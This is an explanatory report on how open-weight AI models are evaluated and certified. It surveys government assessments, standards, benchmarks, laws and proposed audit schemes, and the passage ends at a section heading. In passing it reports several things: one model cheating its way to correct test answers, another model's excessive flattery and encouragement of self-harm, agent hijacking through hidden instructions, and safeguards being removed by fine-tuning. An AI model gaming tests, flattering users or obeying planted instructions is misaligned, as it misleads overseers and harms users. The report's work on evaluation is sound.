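# Certifying and benchmarking open-weight AI models: what independent evaluation can tell users about security, reliability and ethics

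## What an open-weight model is, and what a certificate claims

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Most of the prominent ones are language models, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's R1 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. These models take in text and produce text, code or commands for other software. Hospitals, banks, government offices and hobbyists can run such a model on their own machines, often without contact with the developer. They therefore have to check for themselves whether it is secure, reliable and ethical, and few have the staff to do so. Independent evaluation and certification are attempts to let one competent body check a model for many users.

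A model's parameters are usually called weights. They are numbers, billions of them in a large model, that together determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training sets the weights in small steps. At each step, the model predicts the next fragment of a text, a program measures the error, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the prediction better. Later rounds of training adjust the same weights so that the model follows instructions and declines some requests. The file has no separate sections for facts, manners or refusals, and nobody can fully determine a model's behaviour by inspecting its weights, so an evaluator has to run the model and see what it does.

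### From the developer to the user

After training, the developer uploads the weights to a download site, along with a few small files that software needs to load them. The best-known site is Hugging Face. Users can run the model themselves or pay a host, a company that runs open-weight models on its own computers and sells access to them.

Often someone else has modified the model between its release and the user's download. Fine-tuning trains it further on new data, such as legal documents or text in a language that the developer neglected. Quantization stores the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware, usually with some loss of accuracy. People also merge several models into one. A model changed in any of these ways is called a derivative, and a user who believes they are running Qwen may well be running a version that a third party has quantized.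 In a spring review of its own platform, Hugging Face (2026) reported that independent developers accounted for 39% of downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022, and that individuals and small groups concentrate on quantizing, adapting and redistributing other people's models.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale of access to AI models, with open weights near the middle. Towards the closed end, users can only send text to the model through a service and get text back, as with Anthropic's Claude. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a closed model without giving them the weights. At the open end, the developer publishes the training code and training data as well as the weights, and places no restriction on use.

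Open-weight and open source are therefore different things, though the terms are often used interchangeably. Meta, for example, attaches restrictive licence conditions to its Llama models and does not release the training code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition asks for. The Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* argues that users who lack such materials may be unable to audit or secure a system fully. The Initiative is an advocate of open source, but evaluators who have only the weights do face a practical problem, because they cannot search the training data to see whether it contained the test questions.

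At the start of December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models on an index that combines several benchmarks. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had a score that a publicly available closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The lag varies by skill. In October it was six to seven months for cyber capabilities, according to *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

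Use is harder to measure. Hugging Face counted 2.045 billion downloads of Qwen models in 2026 up to August, according to TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*, while Alibaba claimed 3 billion. Neither figure shows how many people use the models. Automated systems repeatedly download the same files, and Hugging Face's count excludes private copies, downloads from other sites and people who use a model through a hosting service.

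Downloads are also very concentrated. In Hugging Face's spring figures, the 200 most popular models accounted for 49.6% of the total, so a few hundred evaluations would cover about half of all downloads. But activity around a new open model peaks almost immediately and lasts about six weeks on average, so a certifier who needs three months will often finish after many users have moved on.

### Scores, test reports and certificates

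Suppose a developer releases a model called Heron (an invented example), and a hospital wants to use it to summarise letters from family doctors.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. The model Heron answers 820 of 1,000 medical exam questions correctly, so it scores 82%. If a rival scores 78% on the same questions under the same conditions, Heron is ahead by that measure. But Heron's score is little evidence that it is good enough at summarising letters, unless someone has shown that models with higher exam scores also summarise better.

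An evaluation is any structured test of a model, including a benchmark. A laboratory might rerun the exam questions itself and then spend two weeks attacking Heron, for instance by hiding instructions in a patient's letter to see whether the model follows them. Its test report would give the version, the settings, the attacks and the results, such as 30 successful attacks in 600 attempts (5%). The hospital would still have to decide whether that rate is acceptable.

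An audit compares evidence with criteria set beforehand. The evidence usually includes records and working practices as well as the model's outputs. Heron's auditor might ask how the developer kept exam questions out of the training data, or check the laboratory's logs against its report. Many writers on AI use "audit" more loosely, for any outside examination.

Certification adds a verdict to an evaluation. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, adopts a definition in which an independent body states that a system "has successfully met some pre-established criteria". The agency notes that this requires an independent evaluation first. If the criterion for Heron is that at most 6% of hidden-instruction attacks succeed, Heron passes, but with a limit of 4% it would fail on the same test results. Even the pass is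 uncertain because, if the attempts were independent, 30 successes in 600 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3.5% to 7%. The verdict also covers only the criteria, so Heron could hold a valid security certificate and still summarise letters badly.

In accreditation, a higher body examines the certifier or the laboratory and recognises it as competent and impartial for a stated kind of work. In many countries the government appoints this body. The accreditor never tests Heron. Anyone can issue a certificate, so accreditation gives the hospital a reason to trust the certifier.

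In July 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released the month before. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the highest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, but that it was still well short of the strongest closed American models. The assessment is a test report. It compares GLM-5.2 with other models but sets no pass mark, so it is neither an approval nor a condemnation.

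Conformity assessment, the practice of checking things against requirements, also classifies assessments by who carries them out. In a first-party assessment the developer tests its own model, as when Heron's maker publishes a table of scores on release day. The developer knows the model best but also has the most to gain from a flattering result. In a second-party assessment the tester is a customer or someone else with an interest in using the model, as when the hospital tries Heron on 200 of its own old letters. That test is the most relevant one for the hospital but almost no use to a bank. A third-party assessor is independent of both developer and user, and its results can serve many buyers at once. Certification in the strict sense is always third-party. CAISI is a third party in relation to Z.ai, though it is part of a government that buys AI systems, competes with China and so has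 interests of its own.

Certificates also differ in what the certifier examined. A certificate for Heron applies to a particular set of weights, run in a stated way. The hospital will use a product that combines Heron with written instructions, a filter on what goes in and out, a connection to patient records, and a screen on which a doctor checks the summary. A well-designed product may be safe enough even if its model is weak, but access to too many records may make a product unsafe even if its model is sound. A certificate for the company that made Heron covers how the company manages its work, which can be orderly even if the model it releases is bad. The certifier might check, for example, whether the company keeps records of its tests and whether a named person answers for the risks.

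### Trust, and whose risk

A model is trustworthy if it deserves to be relied on for the task at hand, and trusted if people do rely on it. A certification scheme is meant to help people trust the models that are trustworthy and only those. It can fail by leading people to rely on a bad model or reject a good one.

The second failure is easy to underrate. Suppose certifiers test 100 models, 10 of which are unsafe, and their test is right nine times in ten for safe and unsafe models alike. They catch nine of the unsafe models and certify the tenth, which people then rely on more than they would have without the certificate. They also fail nine of the 90 safe models, so half of the 18 models they reject are safe.

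A wrong rejection does more harm when certification is mandatory. NTIA thought that a voluntary scheme, if rigorous and independent, could help buyers choose and make developers compete on trustworthiness. A developer wrongly rejected under such a scheme loses some customers. If the law requires certification before release, the same mistake keeps a good model off the market, and NTIA noted the concern that such licensing would favour established companies.

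Users and the public have different interests in an open-weight model. Users want it to work, and not to leak data or obey a stranger. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that open weights let users keep their data away from the provider, adapt the model to a task, and build on something that no provider can change or withdraw. People who never use the model may be harmed by someone else's altered copy, such as one from which a criminal has removed the safeguards meant to stop it from helping with harmful requests.

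These interests can conflict over a single fact. CAISI's finding on GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities is good news for a security team that wants to find the holes in its own network, but bad news for everyone whose network the model could help to attack. A certificate of "safety" therefore means very little unless the certifier makes clear whose safety it covers.

### What open weights change for the certifier

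Anyone who holds the weights can change them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that a user can switch off any filter the developer ships alongside the model, and can undo the safeguards inside it with enough fine-tuning on enough data. An open-weight model also often passes through several parties in several countries, any of whom can introduce a fault, by accident or on purpose. A certificate for Heron covers only the files that the laboratory tested, even though every derivative also carries the name "Heron".

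The developer cannot take the weights back, either. Casper and colleagues contrast two releases by OpenAI. After an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a closed model, outside evaluators found excessive flattery and encouragement of self-harm, and OpenAI returned to an earlier version. It could not do this for users of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. A download site can delete the files, which Bengio and colleagues note deters many casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can still use it or post it elsewhere. If a certifier finds a fault in Heron, it can withdraw the certificate, but the model stays in use. The developer cannot recall it as a manufacturer can recall a dangerous certified appliance, and there is no list of owners to notify.

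Once the weights are public, no one can monitor their use centrally either. The company behind a closed model can check who its customers are, look for misuse in their requests and close accounts. Losing this oversight hurts certifiers as much as the police, because certifiers learn what their tests missed from reports of failures in use. With an open-weight model, they get those reports only if users choose to send them.

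Open weights make evaluation easier in one respect, because any evaluator can test the actual files without the developer's permission. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, without going through the developers' services. An evaluator of a closed model depends on whatever access the developer grants, usually cannot examine the model's internals, and cannot be sure that customers will get the same version next month. With open weights, a second laboratory can repeat the test on identical files and publicly dispute the first result. Bengio and colleagues think that having more testers makes it more likely that someone will find harmful flaws, though they add that nothing guarantees it.

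However, this advantage begins only when the weights are released. When AISI published its results in July, it was still waiting to test Kimi K3, whose weights were due at the end of that month. An outsider who works without permission gets the files on the same day as everyone else, and by then the release is irreversible. Testing earlier requires the developer's help. Bengio and colleagues mention that the developer could give auditors full access before release, or release the model in stages to progressively larger groups.

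## The bodies, standards and marks that already exist

A hospital that wanted to run Heron could look up government reports on similar models, safety grades, openness ratings, and perhaps a certificate for the company that made it. It would be very unlikely to find a certificate for the weights themselves. Most existing schemes either test models without giving a verdict or give a verdict on something else, such as a company's management or a finished product.

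### Government evaluators

The US centre that assessed GLM-5.2 has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The name probably changed around the start of October 2026, since *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) used the old name on 29 September and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used the new one on 12 October. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI of any kind, so the new name does not restrict the centre to systems cleverer than people.

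NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the centre's mandate. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It assesses American systems and those of "adversaries", and checks the adversaries' systems for backdoors, meaning harmful behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. It is also supposed to guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation and help ensure US dominance of international standards. The mandate includes no power to approve or certify a model. By June 2026 the centre had announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for testing before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation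 Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The government funds all this work on a small budget. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, put the centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The story also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had started asking why in August. The claim about publishing seems too sweeping, because the centre published an assessment of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, on 17 September, as Fasano and colleagues mention, and draft guidance in late November.

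The centre can evaluate an open-weight model without an agreement with anyone. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes how staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on the centre's own cloud servers, with the settings Z.ai recommends. They avoided Z.ai's service and other hosts, where the results might have differed, especially on security and safeguards. Before relying on their set-up, they reproduced two of Z.ai's published benchmark scores, because a badly configured model looks weaker than it is.

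To compare models across many benchmarks, the centre borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory. It treats the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. In the version that CAISI (2026) used for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

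A statistical fit finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best match the observed results, with equal weight for each subject area and for each benchmark within an area. The centre publishes ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model rated 400 points higher has odds of ten to one, or about a 91% chance.

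This gives a convenient ranking, but the formula assumes that the stronger model has the same advantage in odds on every task. Real models are better at some tasks than others, so a model could gain its points in mathematics and hacking and still be worse than a lower-ranked model at summarising a doctor's letter.

The centre also fixed its set of benchmarks, including two that were not public, before it saw V4 Pro's results. This matters because a developer can choose which scores to publish. V4 Pro seemed about two months behind the leading American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek selected, but was about eight months behind on CAISI's.

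The centre's reports vary in scope, however. The V4 Pro evaluation covered nine benchmarks in five areas and compared running costs. The GLM-5.2 assessment added safeguards and agent hijacking, in which hidden instructions take over a model that is acting for a user. The centre and its British counterpart evaluated only the cyber capabilities of Moonshot's Kimi K3. None of these three reports measures bias or the handling of personal data. A buyer who hears that the US government has evaluated a model should therefore check what the evaluation covered.

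The choice of models is narrow too. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested two closed American models, OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before their release. Since June 2025, every model singled out for assessment in NIST's list of the centre's work has been Chinese, with American models used for comparison. The list has no similar assessment for a buyer considering Google's Gemma or OpenAI's gpt-oss.

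More thorough assessments take longer to publish. According to CAISI (2026), Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, the centre finished its work on 8 July, and the report came out on 17 July. By then, most of the roughly six-week period when people are most active around a new open model had passed. The Kimi K3 assessment was faster but less thorough. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published it on 23 July, a week after Moonshot made the model available and four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, but based its estimate of K3's overall cyber ability on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

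Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) does similar work with more money. It has voluntary collaborations with several of the large closed-model developers, and it gives away Inspect, its testing software. CAISI used Inspect to evaluate both V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, so the two governments' methods overlap more than their separate reports suggest. When the British government set up the institute in November 2023, it said the evaluations were not meant to designate any system as safe. Most of the institute's published model tests concern closed models. AISI said the July 2026 comparison that included GLM-5.2 was its first public analysis of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber skills. In October it published a study of whether leaving dangerous material out of the training data works as a safeguard for open-weight protein models.

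The two institutes also belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public bodies that first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members run joint exercises and publish advice on measurement. One 2025 exercise on AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The network met again in Seoul in July 2026, according to AISI. The network does not issue verdicts on models, but its work may eventually make one country's test results easier to use in another.

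Other evaluators have tested open-weight models on their own initiative. On 30 October 2026, Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation of GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by Irregular, a private security laboratory. Together with CAISI's assessment and the tests that Fasano and colleagues ran at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, these make at least four outside evaluations of the model in eleven weeks, all concerned with cyber capabilities. Governments have good reason to ask first what an attacker could do with a free model, but the hospital can learn little from these reports about whether GLM-5.3 would invent a diagnosis.

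### Guidance and standards

NIST also writes guidance for other evaluators. AI 800-3, from 2026, advises them to state which statistical model they assume when they analyse results. AI 800-4 collects current practices and difficulties in monitoring AI systems after deployment. The newest text is a draft on "uplift", the extra ability that people gain by using AI. NIST announced it in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) and opened it for comment until 22 February 2027. These documents can improve a test report, but they do not lead to a certificate, and a laboratory that claims to follow NIST guidance is describing its own conduct.

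The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. Companies pay private certification bodies to audit them against this standard, and those that pass receive a certificate. The standard sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, records and reviews through which an organisation controls its work on AI. An auditor might check whether the company assesses the effects of its systems on people and whether staff correct the problems they find. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit every year.

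The standard does not set a minimum accuracy or a maximum rate of successful attacks. A well-run company is probably more likely to make a sound model, but this argument is indirect and gets weaker once someone else has fine-tuned the weights.

In October 2025 IBM presented Granite, its family of open-weight language models, as the first open family to obtain ISO 42001 certification. The certificate covers the management system under which IBM develops Granite, though many readers will have taken the announcement to mean that an auditor had tested the models and passed them. The certificate is useful evidence about IBM, but not about a quantized version of Granite downloaded from a third party.

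A few certifiers have tried to assess the technology more directly. *AI Assessment in Practice*, by Forster, Schilling and colleagues, describes a scheme that Swiss academics developed with the certification company CertX, partly with public money. The team analysed 38 standards, laws and guidance documents and turned them into objectives, each with one or more ways of showing compliance. They also identified 95 technical methods for testing properties such as robustness. The applicant first classifies its system as minimal, limited or high risk, and the certifier checks this classification. The rigour of the assessment depends on the risk level.

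The scheme certifies an AI system in its setting, from the first concept to daily operation. This is more useful to the hospital than certifying the weights alone, because it includes what happens around Heron. But much of the assessment still concerns documents and procedures. For example, to meet the objective of defining performance measures, the applicant chooses suitable measures, states the performance it expects and justifies the choice, so it has a large say in what counts as good. Some of the listed methods also suit older kinds of AI better than language models. These methods include showing which branch of a decision tree led to a result or which coefficient counted most in a linear regression, and language models have no parts that are as easy to interpret.

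The version that Forster and colleagues describe also had uneven coverage, with 62 objectives on human oversight and 36 on reliability, but only five on cybersecurity. Fairness and data privacy were still to be added. They tried their methods on real cases but do not report certifying an open-weight language model.

Two older programmes partly resemble it. France's national metrology laboratory, the LNE, certifies the processes by which a company designs, develops, evaluates and maintains AI. The engineering association IEEE has a programme on transparency, accountability, bias and privacy. Either programme might support a claim about how a product was made, but would not show whether a particular file on Hugging Face is safe to run.

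### Public test suites

AILuminate measures how often a chat system gives harmful answers. It comes from MLCommons, a member-funded non-profit consortium of technology companies and academics. The first full version, released in December 2024, had prompts in twelve hazard categories, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation and suicide. MLCommons published 12,000 prompts for practice and kept another 12,000 hidden so that developers could not train their models on the official test. A group of other AI models judges the answers.

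The result is a grade on a five-step scale from Poor to Excellent. Grades below "Excellent" depend on how a system compares with a reference made from small open models. For "Very Good", it must produce less than half as many harmful answers as the reference. "Excellent" has a fixed limit of fewer than one harmful answer in a thousand. Open-weight models such as Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 have been included from the start. A grade is easier for a buyer to use than a long report, but people could mistake this benchmark result for a safety certificate. It covers only harmful answers in conversation, so a system graded "Very Good" may still follow a malicious instruction in an email or get the dose of a drug wrong.

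Singapore's AI Verify is a testing framework with free software, which the country's media and technology regulator launched in 2022 and a foundation now maintains. Companies use it to assess their own systems, though its name and government backing make it even easier to misread as outside verification. A company answers questions about its procedures, arranged under eleven principles such as transparency, fairness and safety, and runs technical tests, and the software then produces a report. The original tests were for systems that classify or predict from data, so the foundation later added Project Moonshot, a separate tool for language models.

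AI Verify has no pass mark, and Singapore warns that a tested system may still be risky or biased. A company tests its own system unless it hires someone else, so an AI Verify report is usually a first-party assessment. Anyone can run these tools on an open-weight model without asking the developer, which may make them the most practical item on this list for a hospital with a few technical staff. The hospital could adapt the tests to its own letters and repeat them whenever the model changed.

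### What the law requires

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has placed duties on companies that put a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many different tasks, on the European market. Article 53 requires the provider to keep technical documentation for the authorities and give companies that build on the model the information they need. The provider must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the content used to train the model.

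Open models get a partial exemption. If a provider uses a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, it does not have to prepare the documentation for the authorities or the information for other companies. The copyright policy and the training summary are still required. A hospital may receive less paperwork with an open-weight model than with a closed one, on the theory that the hospital can examine the model itself.

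The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 deny the exemption to models whose licences forbid commercial use or restrict companies above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licence, for example, requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission. The exemption also doesn't cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, which it presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ elementary calculations. Providers of these models must evaluate them, including by attacking them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

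A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives providers a way to show that they comply. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to models with systemic risk. The safety chapter calls for independent outside evaluators, but exempts providers in some cases, such as when they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The French developer Mistral signed the code, Meta refused, and the Commission's first list of signatories included no Chinese developer. A company that signs promises to follow the code, but it can do so before anyone outside has examined its model.

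These rules mostly don't apply to people who modify a model. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. Ordinary fine-tuning takes a tiny fraction of that, and quantization takes even less, so many of the versions people download from Hugging Face have no provider of their own under the Act.

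Since August 2026 the Act has also let the Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a simplification package, mainly to delay the rules for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or help decide who gets public benefits. The package left the basic duties of model providers in place.

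High-risk systems will carry the CE mark, which also appears on toys and electrical goods and indicates that a product meets European requirements. The mark applies to the whole system in its intended use, and for most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, the provider does the assessment itself. A buyer can easily misread the mark on a recruitment product that contains Heron. It would not certify Heron, and another company could not rely on it for a different product. The Act does not create a certificate for general-purpose models.

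Since August 2023, China has required companies to complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion. A standards committee issued detailed requirements in February 2024, which later became a national standard. Unlike most Western schemes, they set numerical pass marks. The assessor draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should refuse. It may refuse at most 5% of a set that it should answer, which prevents a model from doing well by refusing everything.

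In China's registration process, "acceptable" partly means politically acceptable, so passing is weak evidence of safety in the sense a European hospital means. Registration also applies only to a service in China. The developer of the GLM models was among the first companies to register one, in August 2023, but a user in Lyon who downloads GLM-5.2 gets the weights without the registered service's filters and monitoring.

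South Korea has chosen a voluntary approach. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for government support of private verification and certification. The Telecommunications Technology Association, a Korean standards and testing body, already awards a certificate of AI trustworthiness to products and services. If a certified product contained an open-weight model, the certificate would apply to the product, as the CE mark does in Europe.

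### Narrow marks and ratings

Fairly Trained is a non-profit organisation that certifies generative AI based on how its developer obtained the training data. An applicant describes its data, its checks on suppliers and its record-keeping in a written submission. Fairly Trained reviews the submission without needing to run the model, and may ask for more information. Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification* lists a submission fee of $150 to $500 and an annual fee of $500 to $6,000, both rising with the applicant's revenue. Fairly Trained reviews each certificate every year.

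If the applicant builds on an existing open model, or uses one to generate training data, that model must meet the same requirements. A company that fine-tunes Llama on licensed medical texts therefore cannot get the certificate unless Llama's training data would also pass. The rule excludes most derivative models, but it keeps the mark meaningful for those that qualify.

One open-weight model, KL3M, has held this certificate, which Fairly Trained awarded in 2024. KL3M is a small language model for legal and business text from the American company 273 Ventures, and its weights are on Hugging Face. The certificate concerns the rights to the training data, so a certified model like KL3M could still be unreliable or easy to attack.

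Openness ratings cover far more models. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) run the European Open Source AI Index, with support from the Dutch Research Council and a university centre for language studies. The index rates each release on 15 features covering availability, documentation and access. The August 2026 version included GLM-5, an earlier relative of GLM-5.2, as well as DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama models. A high rating means that evaluators have more material to examine, but a very open model can still be bad.

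Some non-profit groups rate developers instead. SaferAI, based in France, scores companies on how well they identify, measure and control the risks of their models. The Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies from published documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Both groups have rated Meta, and the Future of Life Institute has also graded DeepSeek and the developer of GLM. These ratings may help a buyer choose between developers but, like an ISO certificate, they do not cover anyone else who modifies the weights.

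### Which schemes certify a model

Fairly Trained's scheme is the only one of these that has clearly certified an open-weight model itself, and its certification covers only the training data. The results most easily mistaken for a model certificate are an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a CE mark, an AI Verify report, an AILuminate grade and a government assessment such as the one of GLM-5.2. The table shows what each scheme covers.

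| Scheme | Object | Who runs it and who pays | What they examine | Outcome | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, now CAISSI | Model | US government | Capabilities, sometimes security and safeguards | Report | DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM models |
| UK AI Security Institute | Model or safeguard | UK government | Mainly dangerous capabilities and safeguards | Report | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro |
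| ISO/IEC 42001 | Company's management system | Private certifiers; the company pays | Policies, records and practices | Certificate | None; IBM's certificate covers its management of Granite |
| CertX scheme | AI system in its setting | CertX and Swiss academics; development partly publicly funded | Documents, processes and technical tests | Certificate | None reported |
| AILuminate | Chat system | MLCommons; its members pay | Harmful answers | Grade | Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and others |
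| AI Verify | AI system | Singapore foundation; users run the tests | Procedures and technical performance | Report, usually on oneself | Open to any |
| EU AI Act, model rules | Model and its provider | European Commission; the provider bears the cost | Documentation, and risks for the largest models | Legal duties, no certificate | Included, with partial exemptions |
| Chinese registration | Public service in China | Cyberspace Administration; the provider bears the cost | Training data, answers and refusals | Registration | Only as part of a service |
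| Korean trustworthiness certificate | Product or service | Telecommunications Technology Association | Trustworthiness requirements | Certificate | Only as part of a product |
| Fairly Trained | Training data of a model | Non-profit; the applicant pays | Rights, checks and records | Certificate | KL3M |
| European Open Source AI Index | Model release | Academics; Dutch research funding | Openness | Rating | Many, including GLM-5 |
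| SaferAI, Future of Life Institute | Company | Non-profits | Risk management and safety practices | Score or grade | None; they rate developers |

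## Proposals for new schemes, and who would have to take part

Several groups have proposed ways to fill the gaps between these schemes. Some want evaluators to test a model's weights in the most dangerous form anyone could give them. Others would audit the whole company behind a model, or judge a finished product by what it does for its users. The groups also disagree about whether testing must happen before release and whether a developer may refuse it.

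### What to examine

Researchers designed most evaluation methods for closed models, whose owners keep control of them. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, published by the research institute RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that these methods overlook risks particular to open weights, and propose "proportional evaluation" instead. They reviewed evaluation practices for 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, and compared them with four requirements the team had set. One family met all four, and most met none. The review covered how these models were tested, so it does not show that the other 36 families are dangerous.

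*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly complains, citing the RAND paper, that few assessments of open-weight models consider the worst case, which includes what a model could do after someone had fine-tuned it for harm. But it acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to estimate the worst case rigorously. A scheme that required such an assessment today would have to accept a rough estimate.

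In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) also want developers to judge a model by what a well-resourced outsider could get out of it through fine-tuning. Three of the eight authors work at Z.ai and the other five at Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise. Suppose Heron refuses to help with cyberattacks. A professional team could remove the refusals and upload the result, and people without the team's skill could then download it. The framework therefore recommends lower limits on dangerous capabilities for open models than for closed ones.

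To decide whether a model has crossed a limit, the developer considers where people will use it, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could withstand the harm. The model crosses the limit when the first three together outweigh society's ability to withstand the harm. It then falls into a green zone (full release), a yellow zone (restricted or gradual release) or a red zone (no release for the time being). The method relies on one overall judgement, with no formula, so two honest evaluators could put Heron in different zones, and a certifier would need more definite criteria.

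The amount of testing would depend on how an open model compares with the best closed models. A model that surpassed them would get the most intensive evaluation and a third-party audit, while one well below them would need only a simplified evaluation. The reasoning is that an open model adds little risk if it only offers what people can already get cheaply elsewhere.

GLM-5.2 is a difficult case for this rule. It might have qualified for the lightest treatment because CAISI found it well short of the strongest closed American models, yet it was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks when it came out. The comparison with closed models is valid only if attackers can use those models just as freely. It understates how much GLM-5.2 helps a criminal whose account a closed provider would shut down.

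In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose auditing the company that develops a model. They argue that tests of a single model miss risks in how a company protects its weights, makes decisions about safety, and uses models internally before release. The auditors would see confidential information, such as records of training and company decisions, and interview staff. They would check the company's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with relevant standards.

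The proposal grades audits by four AI Assurance Levels. At AAL-1, which the authors consider the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-2 involves more non-public information and a broader look at the company. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out serious deception. The authors recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, but think that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. The levels express confidence in the audit's conclusions, so an AAL-4 audit could conclude with great confidence that a company was careless.

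The proposal defines "frontier" as general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best, which would include the leading open-weight models. As with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, users would learn little about a derivative from a good report on Heron's developer. But the proposed rule that audit findings lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true would suit open weights well. A certifier could apply it to any change in Heron's weights.

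*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) proposes certifying outcomes, meaning a system's effects on people and institutions once it is in use. It classes benchmark scores and refusal rates as outputs. For the hospital, an outcome might be whether doctors who read Heron's summaries overlook fewer important facts than doctors who read the original letters. The paper calls for evidence that a system brings benefits as well as evidence that it avoids harm.

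Part of the argument for certification is economic and draws on George Akerlof's theory of the "market for lemons". If buyers cannot distinguish a carefully tested system from one that is only advertised as safe, they discount every maker's claims. The careful company then cannot charge more to recover the cost of testing, so it has less reason to test. Publishing the results does not fully solve this, because a company that describes its model's weaknesses gives competitors and potential litigants information to use against it, while a rival that publishes nothing avoids these risks. In a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, 73% expected companies with stronger practices to do better financially, but only 27% thought they had in-house expertise on the subject. The survey was small and measured expectations, so it does not show that certified companies would earn more.

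This is probably the most useful proposal for the hospital, since the certificate would apply to the version of Heron that it runs, with the filters and checks around it. A second hospital with different letters and habits might need its own assessment. The evidence also accumulates only after people start using a system, when the weights have already been public for months. The scheme would not cover people who want to misuse a model, because they will not apply for a certificate.

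### Testing while there is still a choice

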